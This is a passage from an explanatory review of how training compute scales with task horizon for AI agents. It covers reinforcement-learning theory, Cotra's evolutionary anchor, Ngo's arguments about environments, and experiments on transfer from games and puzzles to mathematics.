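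Each time the agent takes an action in some state, the algorithm records what happened next. The rules of the environment stay the same throughout an episode, so a record from step 5 is just as useful for predicting step 500. The algorithm splices these records into artificial episodes to evaluate policies that the agent has never tried. It runs a new episode only if it lacks the records to simulate a policy reliably. Longer episodes produce more records, so the agent needs hardly any more episodes as their length grows.

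Later work removed the logarithm. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of episodes can be completely independent of T, but their bound grows exponentially with the number of states. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) replaced the exponential with a polynomial. In the most recent result, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, showed that an agent can get within ε of the best possible reward in roughly

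SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε

episodes, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The first term is the best that any algorithm can achieve, apart from logarithmic factors, and it is the same for problems that last a single step. The second term can be enormous. With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 10²⁰. These are guarantees for the worst case, and an algorithm might do far better in practice, but nobody could plan a training run around them.

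The assumptions also fit slow real-world tasks poorly. All these proofs require a finite list of states that the agent can visit repeatedly. A language-model agent's state includes everything it has read and written so far, so it almost never sees the same state twice and the algorithm has nothing to splice together. The proofs also require the rules to stay the same from one step to the next, but a company's market in its tenth year may differ greatly from its market in the first. If the rules can change at every step, as Zhou and colleagues explain, there is more to learn in a longer episode, and the number of episodes again grows in proportion to T.

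Another assumption is that the total reward per episode never exceeds 1. This makes it fair to compare short and long episodes, but it also means that success is measured as a share of the total possible reward. A shop that wastes one day's profit loses a tenth of its reward in a 10-day episode but only a thousandth in a 1,000-day one.

Even where the assumptions hold, training on long tasks still takes a lot of computation. The results are stated in episodes, and an episode of 10,000 steps takes 100 times as much computation to run as one of 100 steps. Li and colleagues note that any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to T. The theorems are therefore consistent with Cotra's formula, in which the number of samples doesn't depend on H and the computation per sample is proportional to H.

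### Scores that come only at the end

The algorithms above observe a reward at every step, but many slow tasks produce only one score, when the episode ends. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares these two kinds of feedback for an agent that learns from existing records. It proves that an agent with only final scores can estimate a reward for each step by finding the values that best add up to the observed totals. Final scores are then no worse than step-by-step scores, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

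A polynomial factor can still be large. In their theorem, the error in estimating a policy's reward is at most proportional to

T^(3/2) × √(C/n)

where n is the number of recorded episodes, and C measures how well those records cover what the policy does. Keeping the same guarantee for an episode ten times as long could require 1,000 times as many records. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) narrows this down and puts the price of having only final scores at a single extra factor of T. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies the related problem of finding errors in a chain of reasoning with n steps, and concludes that a learner told only whether the final answer is right needs about n/ln n times as many examples. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

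The last two results suggest that an agent that learns only from final scores needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to the number of steps in each. If its episodes become ten times as long, it might then need ten times as many of them, and so 100 times as much experience.

The coefficient C may be a bigger obstacle. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a situation and how often that situation occurs in the records. If a successful company faces some decision in 1% of its steps, but that decision makes up only 0.001% of the steps in the records, C is at least 1,000 and the learner needs 1,000 times as much data. If the decision never appears in the records, there is no guarantee. Even a large number of records from small firms may be of little use for learning to run a large one.

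### One bit per episode

Ord had earlier approached the cost of late feedback through information theory, in the essay that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published. If an episode ends in a pass or a fail, the reward provides at most one bit of information, no matter how long the episode was. The average number of bits depends on the probability of success, p, through the binary entropy formula:

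b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, b is exactly 1 bit. At 1%, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, so the agent needs about twelve episodes to get one bit. Most of those episodes are predictable failures. b is the same at 99%, which is a problem for developers trying to make a fairly reliable agent very reliable.

Pretraining provides much more information. A language model chooses among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. Once the model predicts text well, each token still provides about 3 bits. As a rough check, the essay divides the capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ tokens of training text, which also gives 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning, reasoning models at the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode and received at most one bit in return. For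 a software task that takes a person an hour and a half, an episode could plausibly be a million tokens long. In pretraining, that much text would provide about 3 million bits.

The prospects look even worse for slow tasks. The essay cites the writer Steve Newman's point that an agent practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of information from each month of work. Information per token halves whenever episode length doubles, so this argument, like Cotra's formula, implies that the compute needed for learning rises in proportion to episode length.

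The essay itself gives reasons for caution. First, some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is almost always useful, but much of the information from pretraining is not, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Second, a pretrained model may need very few bits if it already has the necessary abilities and only has to learn when to use them. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 strategies takes about ten bits.

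Partial credit can also raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle provide 32 bits, although according to the essay a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful ones. For the online shop, monthly accounts would provide twelve scores a year instead of one. The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. An agent also reads a lot of text during an episode, including error messages and customers' replies, and a developer could train it to predict that text, as in pretraining.

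Reinforcement learning has worked very well for a method that supplies so little information, and this needs explaining. The essay's hypothesis is that it produces deep ability in the areas that developers train on and little improvement elsewhere, while pretraining produces breadth. If this is right, reinforcement learning on fast tasks would be a poor route to *general* intelligence, even where it produces superhuman specialists. But learning from few bits isn't necessarily narrow, because a single habit, such as checking one's work, could help with many kinds of task.

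### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord's later paper uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models to estimate how much extra computation improves performance. On AIME, a mathematics competition, giving a trained model 100 times as much computation per question raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. A chart for o3 showed a similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as training computation increased 10,000-fold.

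These gains initially required little extra computation because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the pretraining computation adds only about 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected that there might be another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before such increases became impractical.

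He links these poor returns to the lack of information per episode, but that lack alone doesn't explain them. If reinforcement learning always provided a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining, it would need 10,000 times as much computation to reach the same level, though each doubling of computation would still improve performance as much as it does in pretraining. The returns get worse only if the information per token keeps falling during training. Longer episodes could have this effect. If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps completed, total computation grows as the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. On a chart with a logarithmic scale for computation, that would halve the slope.

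Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is too little data for strong conclusions. The estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on a chart from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the computation axis. Ord found another version with relative numbers, which confirms the range but adds no points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added computation as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost, and that better and more varied training tasks have probably made it more efficient since.

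Finished models have become more efficient to run. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used around 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million in December. This doesn't measure the efficiency of training, but it weakens the claim that long reasoning will continue to require so much computation. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on one kind of mathematics problem.

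### How much of the training has to be long

The compute needed for a long horizon also depends on how much of the training requires it. Suppose that in the table above, one sample in a million lasted a month and all the others lasted a second. The average horizon would be 3.6 seconds, and training would take 3.6 × 10³⁰ operations instead of 2.6 × 10³⁶. The long samples would then affect the estimate less than many of its other uncertainties. But there would still be 100 million of them, far more than anyone could collect from real businesses, so they would have to come from a simulator or make up an even smaller share.

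Epoch's main objection to using horizon length for forecasts is that a developer can train a model mostly on short tasks and rely on transfer, or use a curriculum that moves gradually from short tasks to long ones. Language models already follow this pattern, since pretraining scores every token and the later stages score whole answers. People may learn similarly. Someone learning to run a company gets a lot of feedback within hours or days, for example when a meeting goes badly or a customer complains. Epoch therefore leans towards shorter horizons, but doesn't know how to break a long task into short ones or how much each part matters.

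Cotra had anticipated much of this. She points out that people can immediately reward a decision they expect to have good results later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Some skills might also extend from short tasks to long ones. A model that learns the rules of addition from short numbers may be able to add much longer ones. Some long-term behaviour is also simple to learn. She imagines an agent with a complicated body that earns a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. The agent gets quick feedback on the hard part, which is learning to move. Feedback on which direction to go comes much later, but that lesson is so simple that a few examples may be enough.

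To see how such transfer would affect the total, she considers horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), each ten times as long as the one before. A fraction q of the training samples has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and training costs about 150,000 times as much.

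The value of q depends on how well short-horizon skills transfer to longer tasks, which none of this theory can determine. The theorems about episodes assume that the agent trains in the same environment in which it later has to perform, so they don't cover transfer. The formula gives the training cost for any value of q, subject to its other assumptions, but we need experiments to find out how much of what a model needs to run a company it can learn from programming puzzles.

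## Evolution and the history of game-playing AI as evidence

Natural selection produced one general intelligence by trial and error. It worked on animals for more than half a billion years in a slow, complicated world, and one of the resulting species can do mathematics and run companies. AI researchers have spent decades building programs for games, which are fast, simple worlds, but the best of those programs could only play games. This contrast may suggest that general intelligence requires a world like ours. Richard Ngo examined how much this kind of evidence can show in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020).

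### Easy paths and hard paths

For any training environment, Ngo asks how far a generally intelligent agent would outperform agents with only narrow skills, and whether small improvements lead from an untrained network to a generally intelligent one.

A simulated online shop shows why both questions matter. If the simulator always sends the same 100 customers, an agent can memorise what each will pay, and an agent that understood people in general would earn no more. If every customer is new, general understanding would earn more, but training might still never produce it. Training makes small adjustments, and an agent with decent pricing rules may lose money when it starts to replace them with rough guesses about what people want. Such an agent is stuck in a *local minimum*, where every small change makes it worse even though a much better agent is possible.

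The *easy paths hypothesis* is that many environments reward general intelligence and also lead training towards it. According to the *hard paths hypothesis*, such environments are rare, and most environments produce specialists unless designers include particular features. Ngo suggests competition among agents that keep improving, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as possible features. He considers the hard paths hypothesis plausible but is very uncertain. Which hypothesis is right also depends on the training method, since a perfect optimiser would never get stuck. He assumes methods similar to today's, and networks with little built-in knowledge, so that most of what they learn comes from the environment.

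The hard paths hypothesis supports slow environments only if the features needed for general intelligence are themselves slow or take a lot of compute to simulate. The missing feature might instead be something that fast tasks can include, such as competition. If paths to general intelligence are easy, developers can choose environments that take little compute.

### Chess, Go and StarCraft

Programs became superhuman at chess without something like general intelligence, which people once thought they would need. Programs for Go and for StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies, didn't need it either. Ngo concludes that neural networks become good at exactly what they get feedback on. Large networks can even memorise random feedback. Developers can only score performance on particular tasks, so they can't directly reward a network for handling tasks that aren't in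 its training.

This history is strong evidence that mastering one hard game isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about training on thousands of varied tasks, because none of these programs did that. Nor had any of them first learned from a large body of general text. Board games also give a general agent no advantage. Knowing about money or chemistry doesn't help win at Go, so a network that used part of its capacity for such knowledge would probably play slightly worse than a specialist of the same size. Training on Go would therefore produce specialists even if training in richer environments could easily lead to general intelligence.

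Ngo doubts that variety alone would solve the problem, because no training set could cover everything that people want AGI to do. *Regularisation*, a family of techniques that discourage networks from memorising, should help. But it is usually used to help networks do well on new examples of a familiar task, and he points out that nobody knows how this relates to much broader generalisation, such as people's ability to do mathematics, which they didn't evolve to do.

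### What human evolution proves

Human evolution proves that general intelligence can arise in an environment nobody designed to produce it, but we can't infer from this how likely that was or how rare suitable environments are. The reason is an *observation selection effect*. Only intelligent beings can ask how they evolved, and they will always find that their own environment produced intelligence, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in a trillion.

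Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) works out how much this objection weakens the evolutionary argument. It compares the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, we should reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who actually exist. On both hypotheses, all evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't favour either one.

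Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Philosophers still disagree about which assumption is right.

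Even without the self-indication assumption, other animals provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also very intelligent. We could have evolved to observe this even if no other lineage had produced intelligent animals, so the step from simple nerves to a crow's intelligence is probably not extremely hard.

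This evidence has gaps. The shared ancestor may have had some rare trait that made later intelligence possible. A crow's kind of intelligence also may not scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other work. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

The timing of evolution provides another clue. Suppose many people each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years took them only a fraction of an hour. On average, they have about as much time left at the end as they spent on each hard lock. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, which suggests that the hard steps in our evolution were roughly that far apart and that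 there were fewer than eight of them. Probably at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This makes a long series of lucky breaks in that period unlikely, but a single one could still make the path from apes to people hard.

### Animals with human-sized brains

One way to test whether easy paths are common is Ngo's thought experiment, which removes the constraint of brain size for other species. In it, an animal species has as many neurons as humans do, but its brain keeps its present size and weight and uses no energy. The animals' bodies stay the same, humans are absent, and only the structure and content of the animals' brains evolve for about a hundred million years. If easy paths are common, many species should become generally intelligent under these conditions.

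Ngo expects most animal species would get better at what they already do but would never discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary to benefit much from communication. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so well that more intelligence would help them little. He lists many features that may have made our ancestors different, including large groups, cooked food, coordinated hunting, long childhoods, teaching and dexterous fingers. If general intelligence required most of these at once, it would be hard to design an environment that produces it.

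The thought experiment's weakness is that its result is a guess. Ngo admits that it also doesn't fully escape the selection effect, because other animals share ancestors and a planet with us. For example, sexual selection might be essential to general intelligence and present in every species he considers, but a simulated environment would lack it unless somebody added it.

Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can design an environment to encourage general intelligence. But Ngo points out that some features may be hard to supply. Even the best video games of 2020 offered far less flexibility in handling and combining objects than the real world does. To learn to invent scientific theories, an agent might need to practise on thousands or millions of example theories, far more than scientists have produced.

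### Was the environment holding AI back?

In a comment on Ngo's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that AI researchers mostly lacked computing power and better algorithms, not environments. He argued that nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a good Go simulator. Agents still struggled with parts of a standard set of 57 Atari games, so adding hundreds more would not have helped. The developers of GPT-3 had more text than they used.

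Ngo replied that the important question was whether better environments would bring AGI closer, not whether researchers had exhausted the existing ones. As a test, he asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their time. He was mainly concerned with the coming decades, and later events partly support him, since AI developers now pay companies such as Mechanize to build training environments. But most of the environments they buy are fast to evaluate, so this doesn't show that environments have to be slow.

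Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, argued that machines can avoid some of evolution's hardest problems. Language is useful only if others already speak and understand it, so evolution had to develop speakers and listeners together. Similarly, many abilities needed to build a technological society bring little benefit before that society exists. Byrnes suspects that these chicken-and-egg problems explain why human intelligence took so long to evolve. A machine can start with human language and what people have written in it. GPT-3 had already learned many human concepts from text, and he thought its architecture limited it more than its environment did.

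Ngo agreed about language but doubted that predicting text would teach a model to reason. GPT-3 could write fluently but arguably couldn't reason. He saw this as the same kind of evidence as chess programs succeeding without general intelligence, though weaker. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, also suspected that the task mattered more than the architecture, but he didn't rule out a larger GPT model learning to reason.

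Developers have since produced strong reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to broadly the same architecture. This suggests that Ngo and Shah were right to focus on the training task, though larger models and better pretraining also helped. But most of the added tasks were in mathematics and programming, which are fast to evaluate. For reasoning, at least, such tasks supplied what the training environment had lacked.

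In 2020, GPT-3 had already made both men less inclined to believe in hard paths. Hard paths had been one of Shah's main reasons for expecting AGI later than many of his colleagues did, so he shortened his forecast. GPT-3 learned from recorded human experience, so their change of mind is stronger evidence for easy paths after pretraining than for easy paths from scratch.

### How much computation evolution used

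If the easy paths hypothesis is wrong, developers might have to repeat something like evolution. Cotra's report on transformative AI estimates how much computation that would take, based on the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Sempere quotes her derivation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. To estimate the computation per second, she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, and she assumes that each one's nervous system performs 10,000 operations per second, which makes 10²⁵ in total. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ operations per second would add only 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of evolutionary history there were no humans at all. The total is

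10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations

This is a thousand times her median estimate for training with year-long horizons. She intends it as a rough upper limit, assuming that human engineers can search for intelligence at least as efficiently as natural selection did.

AI researchers could probably search for intelligence much more efficiently than evolution did. Natural selection favoured resistance to parasites as well as intelligence, and it selected against larger brains because they use more energy. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably far larger than the search for intelligence required. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't tell whether by 5, 10 or 25.

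The selection effect raises the estimate. If evolution produces intelligence on very few planets, a developer might have to repeat the process many times. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate by Ege Erdil, who later co-founded Mechanize, that correcting for this adds zero to six orders of magnitude. No correction is needed if the important abilities all appeared within the last 10 million years, because hard steps should be much further apart than that.

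These uncertainties are large in both directions, so 10⁴¹ isn't a reliable upper limit. It also had little effect on Cotra's forecast. She gave it a weight of 10%, and Astral Codex Ten notes that her results barely change if one keeps only the estimate based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

### The cost of the world around the brains

Sempere objects that the estimate counts only the brains. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so repeating evolution would also mean simulating the animal's environment, just as training a Go program means simulating the board as well as the network. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the environment would have to be. He suggests a low end of something like Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. The high end is a whole planet with a complex atmosphere, which could far exceed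 the capacity of existing supercomputers.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to quantify this range. Running Minecraft on one computer throughout evolutionary history would take 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and running a supercomputer's simulation of the atmosphere for that long would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible compared with 10⁴¹. But all the animals on Earth probably could not share one copy of Minecraft. At the other extreme, they cite a calculation that simulating life and its surroundings atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ operations. This assumes one operation per atom per second, which they consider far too low.

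One reply to *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* gives a realistic middle estimate of the computation needed to simulate the environment. If the brains use 10²⁵ operations per second, using another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over Earth's 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that would give each 10-by-10-metre square almost 10¹² operations per second, comparable to a good graphics card, which might be enough for detailed physics. But if each nematode needed its own simulation, it would get only about 4,000 operations per second. The commenter doubts that the worms matter and would instead divide the computation among 10 billion human-sized creatures, giving each enough for a nearly photorealistic world.

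The answer depends so much on which creatures count because the ratio of compute for the simulated world to compute for the brain varies with brain size. A graphics card that performs 10¹² operations per second uses 100 million times as much compute as a nematode's nervous system, but only a thousandth as much as a human brain on Cotra's estimate. Simulating a separate world for each creature therefore adds little to the compute needed for large brains, but vastly increases the compute needed for small ones. Sempere's objection matters most if a developer has to start with worms. It matters less for an agent that starts with a large pretrained network, which is much closer to the human case.

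Cotra considered in her report how much compute the environment would need and expected the agent to use most of the total, though she was less sure of this for rich simulated worlds. Another commenter suggested that a training run on the scale of evolution might use fairly simple games for an extremely long time. The environment would then need little compute, but this works only if training on simple games can lead to general intelligence, which is false under the hard paths hypothesis. Ahuja and Schmidt ran into the same difficulty when they tried to identify the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up partly because the result would reflect their own speculation rather than what evolution had needed.

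Computing power wouldn't remove the latency either, because each generation has to live before the next can inherit anything from it. To fit a billion years into thirty, a simulation would have to run about 33 million times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom considered evolving robots in the real world instead, which would avoid the computation needed to simulate it. They estimated that this approach might take millions of years to repeat the important developments.

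### Generation times and learning to learn

Cotra also draws on natural history to suggest that learning to learn may have an effective horizon of months or years. Many animals can learn things that their ancestors never did. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide blind people or find explosives. Cotra infers that natural selection improved this ability over hundreds of millions of generations, and she takes the length of a generation as a first guess at the horizon.

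However, generation times may reflect how natural selection works more than what learning requires. Natural selection can act only through survival and reproduction, even when it improves a simple reflex. For example, frogs' aim at flies improved over generations of a year or more, but an engineer could score each attempt in less than a second. An ability that evolved over long generations could therefore still be learned with a short horizon.

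A generation could also be too short. Suppose animals have one surviving offspring on average, with a standard deviation of one, and a mutation raises the average by 1%. By the same formula as for the shop's profits, it takes about 80,000 lives with the mutation and as many without it to distinguish the improvement from luck.

By 2022, Cotra gave this argument less weight. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently, because automating AI research with skills they had practised extensively could be enough. She hadn't seen much evidence that models could be trained to learn efficiently with little compute. GPT-3 could pick up a translation task from a couple of examples, but a bilingual person would also understand the task almost immediately, so this tests learning that takes a person seconds.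 She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play a new one within a few hours. General intelligence includes the ability to learn unfamiliar work, so her change of mind makes transformative AI seem easier to train, but not general intelligence.

We can't tell from evolution whether slow feedback was necessary for general intelligence, because every species evolved with it. Natural selection acted on each animal's whole life, including the delayed consequences of its decisions. That may be why people can plan years ahead, or it may simply be the only way natural selection can work. To find out, we would need to compare our ancestors with a species that evolved through quick tests of separate skills.

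Human history does provide evidence of transfer. Our distant ancestors never practised algebra or managed a company, so the abilities they evolved must have been useful far beyond their original environment. But this was transfer from a slow, social and physical world to mathematics. Developers who train agents only on mathematics and code need transfer in the opposite direction, and evolution provides no example of that.

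## Experiments on transfer from cheap games and puzzles

Researchers can test some of the questions that evolution leaves open by training an agent on tasks that are quick to run and score, then trying it on kinds of tasks it never practised. The first large experiments used agents that started with no knowledge, so anything they could do on new tasks came from that training.

### Agents trained from scratch

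In 2021 DeepMind tried to train agents that were more general than the specialists it had built for Go and StarCraft. Its researchers created XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the landscapes and the games that agents play. One game might require an agent to stand near a yellow pyramid, and another to stay out of an opponent's sight. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The resulting agents showed some competence at every game that the researchers had held back for testing, except a few that people couldn't do either.

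DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to learn during the test. It played an unfamiliar task several times in a row and could remember earlier trials, but its network's parameters stayed fixed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that extra trials raised its score on over 80% of the tasks. The researchers also gave 30 hand-written tasks to AdA and human players. On most of them, both improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans'.

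AdA came close to the quick learning of new video games that would have impressed Cotra in 2022. It shows that fast tasks can teach an agent to learn. But its new tasks used the same simulator, physics and kinds of goal as its training.

*Kinetix* (2024) applied a similar method to a simulated two-dimensional physics world. A program generated tens of millions of small machines out of shapes, joints and motors, and the agent had to operate each one so that a green shape touched a blue one without touching a red one. The trained agent could solve some human-designed levels without practicing on them. With further training, it also mastered some levels that an agent trained from scratch never solved.

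In all three projects, the agents' skills transferred to new tasks only within the simulator. Variety clearly helped, because these agents could handle far more new tasks than a Go program can. But none of them learned anything that would help with a mathematics problem or a job. This is only weak evidence against fast-to-evaluate tasks in general, since these worlds, like Go, gave an agent no reason to learn such things. A fairer test would measure how quickly AdA learns something outside XLand, but AdA was built for XLand's images and controls and would have to be modified first.

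### A hundred games against mathematics and code

Transfer is much easier to measure in a language model, because it can attempt any test that researchers can put into words. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) compared training on games with training on mathematics and code. It presented over 360 games as text. The model receives the playing field as a grid of characters, with a legend and a summary of its health or inventory, and replies with a named action such as "move right". The standard games last at most 512 moves, and total scores lie between −1 and 1, which makes the games easier to combine in one training run.

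The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 of these games, including puzzles, mazes, dungeons and arcade games. Training took 100 updates of 1,024 episodes each. The model's average score on new instances of the same games rose from 0.012 to 0.319. The researchers used the same method to train one copy of the original model on 100 hard mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems.

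All of these models were then tested on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of problems that a program generates and checks, in areas such as algebra, geometry and networks. The problems were of 31 types, and each model attempted every problem three times, with up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt. The model trained on games answered correctly in 63.48% of attempts, compared with 62.29% for the model trained on mathematics, 58.98% for the model trained on code and 56.04% for the original model.

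The gain of 7.44 points over the original model is far too large to result from the choice of problems. Accuracy also rose on the 23 types of problem outside the games category, from 48.5% to 58.1% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, so the gain did not come only from problems that resemble games.

The advantage of games over mathematics is much less certain. The model trained on games led by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02, but this interval reflects only the variation among problems and attempts. Each model came from a single training run, and a second run might easily have differed by a point. The model trained on mathematics led at token limits of 2,000 and 8,000, and neither was clearly ahead at 16,000.

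The comparison also favored the games because each game supplied new instances throughout training, while the mathematics run reused the same 100 problems. If that run was as long as the run on games, the model attempted each problem about a thousand times. Training on a larger set of mathematics problems might have produced better results than training on the games.

Some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit. The original model ran out of tokens in 22.55% of its attempts, compared with 6.54% for the model trained on games. The average answer also shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 after training. A model that has learned to avoid unproductive reasoning can score higher without understanding algebra any better. However, doubling the original model's limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 raised its score by less than two points.

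Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tried the model on competition mathematics, using MathArena, and on repairing real software, using two versions of SWE-bench:

| Test | Before games | After games | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 78.55% | 78.42% | −0.14 (−2.46 to +2.19) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 7.99% | 8.85% | +0.87 (−1.56 to +3.30) |

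None of these changes is clearly different from zero. SWE-bench is the closest of the tests to ordinary work, because the model must navigate someone else's code and may take up to 50 turns to fix a bug. A 4-billion-parameter model may be too weak to show an effect there, as it fixed fewer than one bug in ten with or without training on games. Still, the gains from games appeared on short problems with checkable answers, which are also fast to evaluate.

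### From logic puzzles to hard mathematics

Training on fast-to-evaluate tasks may still help with difficult mathematics, despite the lack of improvement on MathArena. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, May 2026) reported a large gain from training on puzzles alone. The experiment used four kinds of logic puzzle to train OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had never had reinforcement learning. One of the puzzles was Bridges, in which the player connects islands so that each has the right number of bridges. The main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The original model solved 16% of them, where a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct.

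The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning had few successes to build on. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, which raised the mathematics score to 23%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the puzzles then raised it to 29%. In a variant that reached 36%, the model earned a bonus for correct solutions that it would have been unlikely to write before reinforcement learning.

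To find out why puzzles helped, the team trained a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning as planning, computing, checking, backtracking and so on. Before training, the model's solutions to the mathematics problems averaged 2.8 passages. Imitating only puzzle solutions raised this to 19.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning then increased the longest unbroken run of computing and checking from 3.2 passages to 6.6, but it also made the model propose 70% fewer hypotheses and backtrack 80% less often. The bonus restored some of this behaviour, which probably helped on problems where the first approach fails.

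This is a plausible explanation of how transfer can work. Backing out of a dead end is useful in both puzzles and mathematics, and a model can learn the habit on tasks where practice takes little compute. The effect is less certain than the rise from 16% to 36% suggests, because each step of that rise amounted to only six or seven problems. On another competition set of 123 problems, the variant with the bonus reached 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after imitation alone. About a third of the main gain also came from copying a model that had itself trained on mathematics. The researchers chose a starting model that already knew a lot of mathematics, so that any gain would come from better searching and checking rather than from learning new mathematical facts.

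### Snake, poker and chess

Training on very simple games can improve a model's results on other tasks. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on two games. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards apples. In the other game, the model had to judge whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. It saw 36,000 examples of each. Its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% on visual mathematics problems, from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic about pictures of coloured blocks. On college-level questions in subjects such as business and medicine, it rose from 45.7% to 47.7%.

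A control experiment shows that the model had to learn to play well to improve on the tests. When the researchers trained it on Snake but rewarded randomly chosen moves, it averaged 49.4% on the first three kinds of test, almost the same as the original 49.1%. With proper rewards, it averaged 62.3%.

The training instructions also contained hints written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Training on Snake raised the mathematics score from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints, but only to 48.0% without them. The gain on pictures of blocks was nearly as large without the hints. Transfer was therefore strong where the test required the same spatial skills as the game, but in mathematics it was small and depended mostly on the hints.

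Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, had Qwen3-4B-Base play against itself at tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. They worried that rewarding only wins would teach tricks that are useless elsewhere, so they changed the training signal for each game to

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

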